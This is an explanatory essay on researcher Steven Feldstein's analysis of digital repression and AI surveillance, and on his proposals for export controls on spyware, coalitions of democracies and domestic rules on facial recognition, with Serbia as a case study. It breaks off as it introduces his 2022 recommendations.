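# Steven Feldstein's proposals for resisting digital repression

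## Who Feldstein is, what he means by digital repression, and what he proposed in 2019

Digital repression is a government's use of phones, the internet and other information technology to surveil, intimidate, coerce or harass its opponents and so deter challenges to the state. Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, measures how far it has spread and proposes ways to resist it. He addresses his proposals to civil society organisations (rights groups, watchdogs and other non-governmental bodies), technology companies and democratic governments.

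Before he studied digital repression, Feldstein worked in the US government. He was counsel to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, then director of policy at the US Agency for International Development, and from 2014 to 2017 a deputy assistant secretary in the State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor. He later held a chair in public affairs at Boise State University. According to the Carnegie Endowment's biography, *Steve Feldstein*, he now directs the Endowment's Democracy, Conflict, and Governance Program. His book *The Rise of Digital Repression* (2021), for which he did field research in Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia, won the 2023 Grawemeyer Award for Ideas Improving World Order. His latest book, *Bytes and Bullets*, on private technology and modern warfare, came out in September 2026.

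### What counts as digital repression

The definition above condenses one from Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), a Carnegie working paper. In the full version, the state must also penalise its target in some way and aim to deter "specific activities or beliefs that challenge the state", so a wiretap on an opposition organiser qualifies but one on a drug smuggler does not.

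By July 2023, in his slides *Measuring Digital Repression* (2023), Feldstein had dropped the penalty and added manipulation to the list of verbs. That fits his own taxonomy better. A government that floods social media with fake supporters may punish nobody in particular, yet disinformation was one of the six techniques he listed in 2019:

| Technique | What Feldstein puts under it |
|---|---|
| Surveillance | Facial recognition and other AI surveillance; monitoring of phones, social media and location; spyware; laws on keeping and disclosing data |
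| Censorship | Blocking, filtering and removing content; laws on blasphemy, "false news", defamation or insulting the monarch; financial targeting of groups |
| Disinformation | Falsehoods from pro-government outlets; trolls, bots and impersonators; manipulation of elections |
| Cyber attacks and hacking | Attacks that knock sites offline; phishing and other intrusions that collect information |
| Internet shutdowns | Total cuts; blackouts or slowdowns of particular services; closed national networks |
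| Targeted arrests and violence | Prosecuting or jailing people for political or social content; attacking or killing users |

Governments can do much of this without advanced technology, using just a lèse-majesté law and police officers who read Facebook. AI surveillance, the monitoring of people by systems that analyse data automatically, is only one entry in the first row. Feldstein gives it so much attention because it makes the other tools more powerful.

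### Why AI suits autocrats, and where it may fail them

*The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, Feldstein's 2019 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, starts from two problems that dictators had long before computers. Repression takes a lot of police and soldiers, who cost money every year, and a force strong enough to crush the opposition is also strong enough to remove the ruler. Political scientists call the second a principal-agent problem, because the agents may have aims of their own. Surveillance software eases both problems, since the ruler needs fewer people and so depends less on their loyalty.

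Software can also monitor more people than human agents can, because it does not tire or lose attention. Feldstein thought this might matter most. Citizens who believe that a machine reads every message have a strong reason to keep quiet, even if the authorities never act against them.

Feldstein also noted that coups accounted for 48.6 percent of autocrats' exits from power between 1946 and 1988, but only 13 percent between 1989 and 2017, by which time popular revolt and electoral defeat had become the most common causes. Autocrats who want to survive therefore now have to watch the public more than the military, and automation helps most with watching the public. In the abstract of his working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* (2019), he listed this as a separate advantage, alongside cost and loyalty.

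Feldstein's main example is Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities have detained a million or more people, mostly Uyghurs. Police there run a platform that combines camera footage, identifying signals from phones and laptops, checkpoint records, and health, banking and legal files. Algorithms look for patterns, and security forces may detain whoever the system flags. But the authorities also built police stations every few hundred feet and staffed them with tens of thousands of agents. They reportedly budgeted $27 million for security-related projects in 2015, and over $1 billion for the first three months of 2017. Feldstein argued that an equivalent system without AI would have cost far more, which is plausible, though he gave no estimate. Xinjiang is stronger evidence that AI can supplement a very large police force than that it can replace one.

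His account has since shifted a little. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) list the advantages as scale, speed and efficiency, and do not mention loyalty. They now emphasize the falling cost of running advanced models, which lets states with less capacity use tools that few governments had in 2021.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that AI can chill speech and help a regime scale up coercion, at least in the short run. They doubt that it can reliably identify troublemakers in advance, because any cut-off between "risky" and "not risky" produces errors. Suppose a city of a million people contains a hundred who would organise a revolt, and the software wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. The police then have a list of about 10,000 innocent people and at most a hundred real organisers. A stricter cut-off removes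 most of the innocent people from the list but also misses some of the organisers.

Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They argue that better engineering will not remove it because genuine threats are rare, citizens adapt (with masks, coded language and private chats), and local officials manipulate the figures their superiors use to judge them. They expect governments to swing between tightening controls and abruptly loosening them, and cite China's sudden retreat from "zero covid" in December 2022 after nationwide protests.

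The covid case fits only loosely, because local officials enforced those lockdowns, and a government can misjudge how much control people will bear even if it uses no algorithm. The dilemma also matters most to a ruler who fears a backlash. In Xinjiang, where Feldstein suspected that the software was producing many false matches, the authorities seem to have accepted the errors. So the reply seriously weakens the idea that AI lets autocrats foresee dissent, but does much less to weaken Feldstein's claim that AI makes it easier to watch and frighten people. On fear, Anastasopoulos and Lian answer that part of the power of surveillance is bluff, and that activists can weaken that power by showing people how often the systems fail.

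### The advice of January 2019

Feldstein's remedies take up less than two pages at the end of the *Journal of Democracy* article. He made five recommendations.

- **Treat the threat as a priority.** Western policymakers should give much more weight to opposing China's development of repressive AI and its spread to other authoritarian governments.
- **Set limits at home.** Democracies buy surveillance technology too, and should decide what uses they will accept and how to regulate the companies involved. Feldstein recalled the Church Committee, the US Senate inquiry of the 1970s that examined domestic spying on civil rights activists and protesters, and warned that police software trained on biased arrest records repeats the bias.
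- **Negotiate international guidelines.** He suggested the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights as a template, and wanted a process open to many parties but resistant to capture by China or other authoritarian governments.
- **Strengthen civil society.** Groups in repressive countries need money, training and technical help; many had moved their work online without using even widely available encryption. Groups in democracies should act as watchdogs over proposed rules and over misuse.
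- **Bring engineers and policymakers together.** The people who design and run AI systems should share responsibility for upholding human rights standards, and regular conversation would let both sides spot misuse early.

One weakness of Feldstein's five proposals is that they are so general that it is hard to disagree with them. He did not name a law to pass, an agency to act or an amount to spend. His advice on civil society is the most concrete, since it at least identifies what the groups lacked.

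The list includes neither export controls, under which a government can require a license for the sale of specified goods abroad or forbid it, nor a formal alliance of democracies. His Carnegie interview *We Need to Get Smart About How Governments Use AI* (2019), published the same month, also omits both. In it, he told US policymakers to take AI more seriously, write rules at home and talk to engineers. In April, in *How artificial intelligence systems could threaten democracy* (2019), an article for a general audience, he only urged policymakers in democracies to think carefully about the risks. The abstract of the April working paper is just as general.

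### Counting AI surveillance

In September 2019 Feldstein published the AI Global Surveillance (AIGS) Index, a country-by-country record of which governments use AI surveillance and who supplies it. He counted three kinds of system: facial recognition; smart policing, in which software analyses large amounts of data to find suspects or predict crimes; and safe-city platforms, which link a city's cameras and sensors to a command centre. One full-time researcher and some volunteers searched public sources for 176 countries, including news reports, company documents and academic articles. They graded the sources by reliability and used blogs and similar material only when other sources supported it.

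Feldstein found AI surveillance in at least 75 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, with Huawei alone in at least 50, and US companies supplied 32. Unexpectedly, 51 percent of advanced democracies used the technology, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies and 41 percent of the regimes in between.

That comparison is easy to misread because Feldstein recorded only whether a government had a technology, not how much it had or what it did with it. Denmark and China are therefore both marked as having all three kinds. He also didn't separate lawful from unlawful use. He explained that governments hide what they do, and that scoring them on so little information would mostly have measured the researcher's own bias. He thinks that whether a government abuses the tools depends on the quality of its governance. Military spending was a better guide than regime type to which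 governments buy them. Of the 50 biggest military spenders, 40 had AI surveillance. Big spenders also tend to have more money and technical capacity, so the democracies' lead may be partly due to wealth.

The research seems to have changed his view of China as well. In January he had described its AI exports as part of a geopolitical strategy. By April he thought the main motive, for the time being, was to dominate the market and make money. In September he reported that Chinese firms were selling to liberal democracies as much as to authoritarian states, and that repressive governments such as Saudi Arabia's bought from several countries, including democracies. He concluded that democracies were failing to control the spread of the technology. Yet he ended the paper by calling for more transparency and public debate, which is a mild remedy for that problem.

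IPVM, a trade publication that covers video surveillance, raised a more basic doubt in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* about whether the index was counting AI at all. The index's sources included case studies from 2009 on simple, non-AI network cameras made by the Swedish firm Axis and used in China and South Korea. One Canadian source concerned leak detection in water pipes. Another described shopping malls that were testing facial recognition, with no government involved. The "key companies" column listed Axis for China but left out Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition firm that did 95 percent of its business there.

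IPVM also found that the figure of 75 countries greatly understated the technology's reach. Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, had made AI a standard part of its range and was selling it in virtually every country.

Feldstein accepted much of this criticism. He updated the index to deal with the Axis sources, removed the malls and relabelled the "smart city" entries that had nothing to do with surveillance. He pointed out that the water pipes had never counted towards Canada's score. He did not change his position on Hikvision, because he wanted to record governments using AI at scale, and a few cameras bought by one police department were little evidence of that. The distinction is fair, but the scale is often missing from public documents. The figure of 75 is best taken as a rough count of governments with documented use. The company rankings deserve less trust, because firms that advertise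 their projects rank higher. For the 2021 book, Feldstein widened the index to 179 countries and to "big-data" surveillance, including the monitoring of social media.

### Repression scores for 2021 and 2025

The AIGS Index shows who has the tools, but Feldstein uses a different measure for repression itself. Feldstein and Joshi report that 86 countries scored above the mean level of digital repression on that measure in 2021 and 91 in 2025, while the mean score rose from 0.12 to 0.16.

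The scale is most likely from Feldstein's own index, described in *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (2026). The index uses data from the Digital Society Project, an academic survey that asks experts on each country about politics online. The project's *DSP Codebook v8* (2026) lists the questions. Feldstein uses the answers to eight of them, which cover internet filtering, internet shutdowns, social media shutdowns, social media censorship, social media monitoring, arrests for political content, and false information spread at home by the government and by political parties. He then uses factor analysis, a statistical method, to estimate one underlying quantity that would explain why the eight tend to rise and fall together, and gives each country a score on it.

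Such scores have no natural unit. Usually, zero is the average across the whole dataset and one unit is about one standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from that average. If Feldstein followed this convention, a rise of 0.04 in four years is small, and well within the range where experts' judgements could differ. The count of countries is even harder to interpret. If the threshold is each year's mean, it moves with countries' scores, so the count could stay flat while every country got worse. Scores from *Digital Repression Index (updated 2021 data)* (2022) can't safely be compared with these either, because Feldstein adjusted five of the variables in that version for how many people use social media.

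Freedom House's separate assessments of internet freedom support the direction of the trend. The US-based watchdog recorded a sixteenth consecutive annual decline in the year to May 2026. Feldstein and Joshi write that AI is "undoubtedly" a big factor in the rise in digital repression, but none of the eight questions is about AI, so the scores cannot be used to test this claim.

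## Export controls, spyware and alliances of democracies

In the four years after January 2019, Feldstein addressed export controls and an alliance of democracies, neither of which was in his first advice. In November 2020 he was sceptical about the alliance. By March 2023 he thought restricting supply was the most realistic way to curb the abuse of commercial spyware, which private firms sell to governments for secretly breaking into phones and computers.

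### How an export control works

Export controls list goods, software and technical knowledge that companies may not sell abroad without permission. Many of the items are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military applications. To export a listed item, a company applies for a licence and tells officials who the buyer is and how the buyer will use it. The officials assess the buyer and may grant the licence, refuse it, or first ask the buyer to promise not to misuse the item or pass it on. About forty states agree on common lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary body, but each state decides on its own licences.

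The United States also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply with US technology. This limits what a listed company can buy, but the company can still sell its products to anyone if it can make them without American parts or services.

Surveillance technology is hard to control because much of it has lawful uses. In his 2019 paper on AI surveillance, Feldstein described a crowd-safety system in Mecca in which wristbands carry each pilgrim's identity, medical needs and location, while cameras analyse the crowd's movement. The same equipment could help prevent a crush or follow a dissident, and a licensing officer can't tell from the order which use the buyer intends.

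There are also many sellers. Feldstein's example was Saudi Arabia, where six companies from four countries had a part:

| Company | Home country | Role in Saudi Arabia in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | Helping the government build safe cities |
| Alibaba | China | Cloud computing centre that might support a smart-city project |
| NEC | Japan | Selling facial recognition cameras |
| BAE | United Kingdom | Had sold mass surveillance systems |
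| Google | United States | Setting up cloud servers |
| Amazon | United States | Cloud computing centre that might support a smart-city project |

A US export control alone could have directly stopped only Google and Amazon from supplying Saudi Arabia. It would also have been awkward to write because hospitals and online shops use cloud computing too, so officials would have had to restrict particular customers or uses instead of the product. Britain could have blocked BAE's systems, and Japan could have blocked NEC's cameras. Even if all three governments had acted together, Saudi Arabia could still have turned to Huawei, which sells complete safe-city systems and helps its customers run them. Some governments deliberately spread their ties. Thai officials told Feldstein that they take care not to rely too heavily on any one side.

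Export controls by one country would mostly have moved the business to suppliers in other countries. Joint controls would have left the Saudis with fewer and perhaps worse options, which is the basic argument for democracies to act together.

### A club of ten democracies

In 2020 several foreign policy writers proposed a "T-10" or "T-12", a club of ten or twelve technologically advanced democracies that would coordinate their technology policies. One of the writers, Richard Fontaine, head of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), made the case at an event that October, recorded in CNAS's *Transcript from Common Code* (2020). He said that technology was at the core of the rivalry with China and that the democracies were "largely disjointed and reactive". If this continued, he argued, they might have to compromise their values and even some of their sovereignty.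 He said a club could share information, set norms for how governments use technology and agree on multilateral export controls, and might later coordinate investment and research. His colleague Martijn Rasser added that no existing group was equipped for the job.

A few weeks later, in *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?*, Feldstein raised four doubts, including that the agenda was too broad. A group focused on containing China would share intelligence, protect semiconductor know-how and align export controls, while one promoting democratic norms would focus on diplomacy and the rules of the internet. He doubted that governments had the time to do both well.

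He also objected that a small club would leave out "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, even though much of the competition with China takes place in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America.

The members would also disagree. The European Union was preparing rules on platforms and AI that could cost American companies a lot of money, and the two sides differed on privacy and data use. Most power over digital policy in Europe had passed from national governments to the EU, so giving seats to two or three European states made little sense. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, had made a similar point at the CNAS event. She wanted some kind of democratic coalition but feared that splitting off individual member states would weaken the EU.

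Feldstein argued that the United States had no settled technology policy. Republicans and Democrats were fighting over monopolies, the legal liability of platforms and alleged bias against conservatives. He compared President Trump's attempt to ban the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat to China's own methods.

Feldstein suggested mending relations with Europe first. He leaned towards a broader, less formal coalition, but he put this as a question and did not work out a plan. Fontaine had anticipated some of these objections, including that the members were not like-minded, but answered mainly that the stakes were too high to wait. That is a reason to try, but it doesn't show that the members would agree.

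Feldstein's doubt about membership is less convincing for export controls, which depend on the countries that sell the technology. The United States, Britain and Japan were home to four of the six companies in Saudi Arabia. Kenya and Brazil matter more as buyers, or for their votes when states negotiate international norms. His broader coalition would include them, but it would also widen the agenda and make agreement harder.

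### The Summit for Democracy

The Biden administration invited a very broad group of countries to the first Summit for Democracy in December 2021. Freedom House rated 77 of them "free", 31 "partly free" and three "not free". In *Who's In and Who's Out From Biden's Democracy Summit*, Feldstein (2021) found eight of the invitations troubling because the countries had exceptionally low democracy scores: Kenya, Zambia, Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Pakistan, Iraq, Serbia and Malaysia. He also worried about Poland, Brazil, India and the Philippines, which had been becoming less democratic.

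Feldstein said diplomacy explained many of the choices about whom to invite. Iraq was invited partly because Israel would otherwise have been the only guest from the Middle East. Pakistan was useful for countering terrorism, and the Philippines for countering China. The administration may have left out Hungary and Turkey to avoid helping their leaders win re-election.

Feldstein said the test would be whether the summit could produce real reforms in the following months and reverse fifteen years of democratic decline. Internet freedom has kept declining every year since, according to Freedom House. But hardly any meeting could have passed that test, and it is fairer to judge the summit by what the governments pledged.

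The main pledge on surveillance exports was the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative. According to DatamarNews' *U.S. touts export curbs on surveillance tools* (2023), the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced it at the first summit, and it led to a voluntary code of conduct at the second, in March 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, listed 24 governments in its announcement, *Biden Administration and International Partners Release Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2023). Twelve were EU members, including France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. The others were the United States, Britain, Norway, Albania, Kosovo, North Macedonia, Canada, Ecuador, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea.

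The full text is on the website of Australia's foreign ministry, as DFAT's *Code of Conduct for Enhancing Export Controls of Goods and Technology*. The members promise to:

- "make efforts to ensure" that their laws can control exports to users who might commit serious human rights abuses;
- ask recipients for assurances against misuse and resale, and require enough information to judge the risk;
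- share information about threats, and develop good practice together;
- consult companies, researchers and civil society, and encourage companies to check for human rights risks;
- help and encourage other states to do the same;
- meet every year, or as often as they agree.

The code does not require governments to refuse any sale. Its members also do not promise to publish their licensing decisions, so outsiders have little way to check whether the code makes any difference. Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), an American law firm, noted that the document was two pages long and non-binding, and thought its effect on US licensing was unclear. The governments that did not sign in March 2023 included Israel, Italy, Greece and Cyprus, all of them important in the spyware trade.

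The United States went further on spyware. Days before the second summit, Biden signed Executive Order 14093. According to the text quoted by Access Now, a digital rights group, the order bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the United States or significant risks of improper use by a foreign government or person. It is therefore not a complete ban. Governments including Canada, Costa Rica, France and Britain also pledged in a joint statement to counter the misuse of spyware, and CNAS (2023) highlighted their willingness to share information and coordinate export controls.

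### Who buys spyware, and why the trade survives

The same month, Feldstein and Brian Kot, then a research assistant at Carnegie, published *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (2023), with an inventory of which governments had bought the technology and from whom. The inventory covers 2011 to 2023 and has a separate entry for each recorded event. It includes spyware and digital forensics tools, which police use to extract data from phones they physically hold, but not equipment for monitoring whole networks.

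Feldstein and Kot found that at least 74 governments had contracted with commercial firms, up from 65 in Feldstein's first version, of December 2020. Part of the rise may come from better press coverage and from the addition of forensics, which is the only reason Argentina and Botswana are on the list. Forty-four of the 74 were autocracies and 30 were democracies. The world has about as many autocracies as democracies, so autocracies seem more likely to buy, which is the opposite of what Feldstein had found for AI surveillance.

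Of the twelve summit guests that worried Feldstein in 2021, ten are in the inventory. (Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are the exceptions.)

Israel was the main supplier. Firms based there or connected to it had sold to 56 of the 74 governments. The best known is NSO Group, whose Pegasus program can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything. The figure of 56 overstates Israel's reach in spyware alone, because it also includes customers of Cellebrite, an Israeli forensics company that had sold to at least 23 governments. Feldstein and Kot warned that journalists had concentrated on a few famous firms and may have missed others. Their estimate that the market was worth over $12 billion is less well supported, since the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, could find no rigorous source for it.

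The spyware trade survives mainly because governments want the product. Two European firms, FinFisher and Hacking Team, once dominated it. Hacking Team never recovered from a huge data leak in 2015, and FinFisher closed by 2022 after German police raids, but governments turned to NSO Group and its rivals Cytrox and Candiru. There is also a second tier of small firms and hackers for hire, some of whom adapt free code from the internet.

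Democracies have also enforced their own rules badly. EU law on dual-use exports is fairly strict, but national governments issue the licences, and spyware companies set up where they face the least scrutiny. One example is Tal Dilian, a former Israeli military intelligence commander whose group, Intellexa, owned Cytrox. Israel did not allow sales of sensitive technology to Bangladesh, but a subsidiary Dilian set up in Cyprus sold phone interception equipment to a Bangladeshi monitoring agency, whose officials later trained in Greece.

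EU governments approved at least 317 surveillance exports between 2015 and 2017 and rejected 14. In 2019, however, they granted 44 licences for such exports and denied 81.

Israel's defence ministry licenses every foreign sale of spyware. It stopped Ukraine from buying Pegasus, reportedly because it did not want to provoke Russia, and kept Estonia from using it against Russian targets. This suggests that export controls can work well when a government cares about the outcome. Israel's government cared about its relations with Russia but gave little weight to the human rights records of spyware customers.

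Feldstein and Kot concluded that the best hope was to restrict supply. They recommended that:

- Europe, Israel and the United States share information and create unified registries of surveillance firms, with disclosure of who owns them;
- the EU set minimum standards for enforcing its export rules;
- Washington press European governments to create their own versions of the Entity List and put NSO Group and Candiru on them;
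- the US government review the privacy risks of digital forensics, which over 2,000 American law enforcement agencies had bought, and temporarily ban its export;
- Washington take a harder line on security partnerships with governments that abuse spyware, such as Bahrain, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates;
- Israel join the Wassenaar Arrangement and take human rights into account, with the threat that more of its firms would otherwise go on the Entity List.

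This is far more specific than his 2019 advice. It seems to conflict with the finding that new sellers replace old ones. Feldstein and Kot answered that the replacements' products are usually less capable. If Egypt has to use a crude program from a small firm, fewer people will have their phones hacked without noticing. That is reasonable, but it holds only if no other top-tier firm takes over, as NSO Group did after Hacking Team.

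They accepted that a government may use spyware within strict legal limits, as a last resort against serious crime or a grave threat to national security, and did not join the UN human rights office and others in calling for a moratorium. Dunja Mijatović, then the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, found it "virtually unimaginable" that Pegasus could ever meet those limits. If she was right, licensing is the wrong tool, because no buyer could use Pegasus lawfully.

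Feldstein and Kot's best evidence that pressure works was what happened to NSO Group. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO Group and Candiru on the Entity List with a "presumption of denial", as Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reported. By 2023, Feldstein and Kot wrote, the listing had driven NSO Group to the verge of bankruptcy.

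### Human rights or economic rivalry?

Later in 2023, Kot argued that the EU and the United States each used export controls both to protect human rights and for "geoeconomics", the use of economic policy to gain advantage over rival states. He was responding to some legal scholars who had argued that the EU used controls for the first purpose and the United States for the second. His essay appeared in *New Digital Dilemmas* (Feldstein, Alimardani and colleagues, 2023), a collection that Feldstein edited.

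Kot pointed out that a 2018 US law made human rights one of the purposes of export controls, and that by March 2023 the Commerce Department had put 74 Chinese agencies and companies on the Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. But the October 2022 restrictions on selling advanced chips to China applied to the whole country, whether or not a buyer was involved in repression. Kot thought this was disproportionate to a human rights aim and concluded that the main purpose was to hold back China's technology. The EU wrote human rights into its export rules in 2021, but when the Netherlands restricted exports of chip-making machines in 2023, one of its stated goals was to preserve Dutch technological leadership.

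Kot showed that both motives were present but did not test which would take priority if they conflicted. Events in 2026 give some indication. In June, Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported that the Entity List had not been updated since October, the longest gap in over a decade. In August, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) described a significant relaxation of AI export controls on the United Arab Emirates, which Feldstein and Kot had named as a habitual abuser of spyware. In November, Washington restricted seven Southeast Asian companies on suspicion that AI chips were reaching China (International Business Times, *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears*, 2026). Although these cases concern chips rather than surveillance tools, commerce and the rivalry with China explain them better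 than human rights do.

### What is left of the US restrictions

In May 2026 Feldstein told NPR that the American push against the spyware industry had reached its "high-water mark" under Biden. "We're starting to see erosion," he said in Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026), and he feared more would follow within months.

The clearest setback came in December 2025, when the Treasury Department lifted sanctions on three senior figures linked to Intellexa, the company behind the Predator spyware. Two months later, a Greek court convicted one of them over abuses of Predator in Greece.

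Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract in 2024 with Paragon Solutions, a spyware firm founded in Israel. The Biden administration suspended the contract to check whether it complied with the executive order, and the Trump administration revived it in August 2025, after an American private equity firm had bought Paragon. Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that the change of owner let ICE get around a ban on foreign-controlled spyware. But the order, as Access Now quotes it, also covers products that foreign governments are likely to misuse, so American ownership alone would not show that the contract complies. Researchers had found Paragon's spyware on the phones of journalists and activists in Italy.

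The contract closed in January 2026. In late May the Department of Homeland Security confirmed that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its new owner, according to a timeline by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. But in April ICE's acting director had told Congress that he had approved the use of spyware, which he did not name, and that the agency complied with Biden's order. The order therefore remained at least formally in force, but the public could not check how ICE applied it.

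Private money has also undercut the policy. The Atlantic Council found that American investment in spyware rose sharply in 2024, while Biden was still president, and that the United States became the largest investor in the council's sample of the market.

NSO Group was still on the Entity List in May 2026, but it no longer looked close to collapse. It had announced its purchase by American investors and appointed David Friedman, Trump's former ambassador to Israel, as chairman, and it was lobbying to get off the list. Feldstein and Kot's best example of economic pressure now looks less convincing, because the listing hurt the company badly but did not put it out of business.

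WhatsApp has also put pressure on NSO Group through the courts. In October 2025 a US judge ordered the company to stop targeting WhatsApp's users, but cut the damages from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO Group has appealed against the order.

Poland, one of the backsliding democracies on Feldstein's 2021 list, is now pursuing its own officials. In the first week of December 2026, Polish prosecutors announced charges against nine people over the use of Pegasus, according to *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026). Tusk, whom the previous government had spied on, alleged that NSO Group "had full access" to what the Polish services collected. The company has long denied this. If it has no such access, it can't check for itself whether a customer is keeping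 a promise not to misuse the program, and the assurances that export officials ask for depend on the buyer's honesty.

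## Rules on facial recognition and AI surveillance inside democracies

A democracy can bind its own police by law, whereas officials who license surveillance exports have to rely on the buyer's promises. In *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* (*Journal of Democracy*, January 2019), Feldstein wrote that democracies "must look inward" as well as oppose surveillance by autocracies. That September he gave the American example of the Baltimore police, who had secretly photographed their whole city from the air, every second, for up to ten hours a day.

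### Three questions for any surveillance measure

Feldstein does not think state surveillance is wrong in itself, since tracking tools help to prevent terrorism and solve crimes. To separate lawful from unlawful surveillance, Feldstein took three questions from international human rights law in his September 2019 paper:

1. **Does domestic law allow it?** The law must be public and precise enough for people to know where they stand. A vague law lets officials do as they like.
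2. **Is it necessary and proportionate?** The surveillance must be "strictly and demonstrably necessary to achieve a legitimate aim", and no more intrusive than that aim requires.
3. **Is the interest behind it legitimate?** Governments usually cite national security or public order. David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, said that the interest must be the whole nation's, and not just that of a government, regime or power group.

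Feldstein added a requirement from the UN human rights office for independent oversight, in which courts authorise surveillance and offer a remedy to people the state has wronged.

A measure has to meet every requirement, so a parliament can't make excessive surveillance acceptable just by legalising it. Feldstein admitted that even democracies with strong courts often fail to meet them all. He was unsure, for example, whether the camera towers on the US-Mexico border met the second requirement.

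Live facial recognition is especially hard to judge on proportionality. A wiretap usually starts with a suspect, but a camera system has to scan everyone who walks past to find one.

### Belgrade's cameras

In 2014 a driver killed a man on a bridge in Belgrade and fled to China. Serbian police sent photos to their Chinese counterparts, who found the driver within three days with the help of surveillance technology, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. Serbian officials were impressed and signed a partnership with Huawei in 2017. In early 2019 they announced 1,000 cameras with face and number-plate recognition at 800 locations in the capital.

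The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, asked the government for details, but the authorities refused many of its requests. Krivokapić (2022), who directs SHARE, recounts in *Starting the Debate on Facial Recognition* how the group then found a case study on Huawei's own website that described the system and the timeline of the deals. The page disappeared the day after SHARE publicised it. The campaigners then asked residents to report cameras and built a public map, which differed greatly from the modest list the police had issued. They also stuck QR codes on camera poles to lead passers-by to their website.

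The project failed Feldstein's first test. Serbia bought the system through a secret contract and had no legal basis for using it, according to Global Voices' *The future of mass surveillance in Serbia* (2023).

Serbia's interior ministry did little better at showing that the surveillance was necessary. It wrote an impact assessment, but SHARE and two other groups concluded that the assessment did not meet the requirements of Serbian data protection law. Statewatch's *Serbia* records that the country's data protection commissioner agreed. Experience in Pakistan doesn't support the ministry's case either. Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, and Feldstein (2022) pointed out in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* that crime in the surrounding province stayed flat or rose over the next several years. This is weak evidence against cameras, because crime might have risen more without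 them, but the government has the burden of proving that they are necessary.

The ministry's stated purpose, catching criminals and terrorists, is legitimate, but campaigners feared that the authorities would also use the cameras against protesters. The stated purpose doesn't show whether they would, so oversight matters a great deal.

Some oversight worked in Serbia. The data protection commissioner, Milan Marinović, told RFE/RL that facial recognition would remain illegal until a proper legal framework was in place, and refused to approve any law that did not separate the police database from ordinary citizens' records. In 2021 the ministry proposed a police law that would have legalised mass biometric surveillance, the automatic identification of people by their faces or other physical features. SHARE discovered the public consultation just before it closed and gathered objections from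 members of the European Parliament and rights groups. The ministry withdrew the proposal within two days.

A second draft, in late 2022, would have let police search for faces in real time, but only in chosen places or for chosen people. Police could also have searched old footage to identify someone or trace a known person's movements, according to SHARE Foundation's *What are the provisions of new policing draft laws*. The government withdrew this draft too.

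The cameras stayed, however. RFE/RL reported after the first withdrawal that Serbia had bought 8,000 cameras and installed thousands of them, but had not activated facial recognition. By June 2024 Serbia still had not legalised facial recognition, and 42 local governments had bought surveillance cameras, some capable of recognising faces, according to Biometric Update's *Serbia’s surveillance systems are rising amid a democratic deficit*. CEPA's *A Disturbing Marriage* describes a network that has spread to highways, police cars and officers' body cameras.

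The campaign therefore stopped the government from legalising facial recognition, but not from building most of the system needed for it. The ministry treats the project's documents as confidential, so outsiders would struggle to find out if someone switched facial recognition on. People still fear political misuse. SHARE Foundation's *Total surveillance law proposed in Serbia* carries a later notice that at least 14 people, including student activists and a member of parliament, had been targets of spyware since the start of 2026.

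### Databases and errors

In 2019, Feldstein worried that few rules governed the image databases used for facial recognition and that the technology's accuracy varied a lot. He noted that the FBI and US immigration officers had searched millions of driving licence photos without the drivers' consent. It was often unclear where the authorities got their images and how long they kept them.

Feldstein's figures on the accuracy of facial recognition measure different things. An independent study of London's Metropolitan Police found that 81 percent of the system's alerts were wrong. US government tests measured how often the software failed to find a photo that was in the database, and that rate fell from 4.0 percent in 2014 to 0.2 percent in 2018. Feldstein explained the gap by saying that the software works well in ideal conditions but struggles with bad weather and blurry images. That is part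 of the explanation, but hardly anyone walking down a street is on a watchlist, so a system can rarely miss a match and still produce mostly false alerts.

Feldstein cited an error rate of nearly 35 percent for darker-skinned women as evidence of false matches. That figure comes from research on software that guesses a person's sex from a photo, so it is weak evidence of how often police systems confuse one person with another. His general point that facial recognition made more mistakes with women and minorities was better supported.

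Greater accuracy would not remove the privacy problem, because a system that made no mistakes would be better at recording who attended a protest as well as at finding a kidnapper.

### What he recommended in 2022

In his 2022 essay for the National Endowment for Democracy, a US foundation that supports democracy abroad, Feldstein paid particular attention to "swing states", which combine democratic and autocratic features. Of the 67 countries he put in this group, 44 already had AI surveillance. Serbia had the lowest electoral democracy score among them.

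His advice, in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, was more detailed than in 2019:

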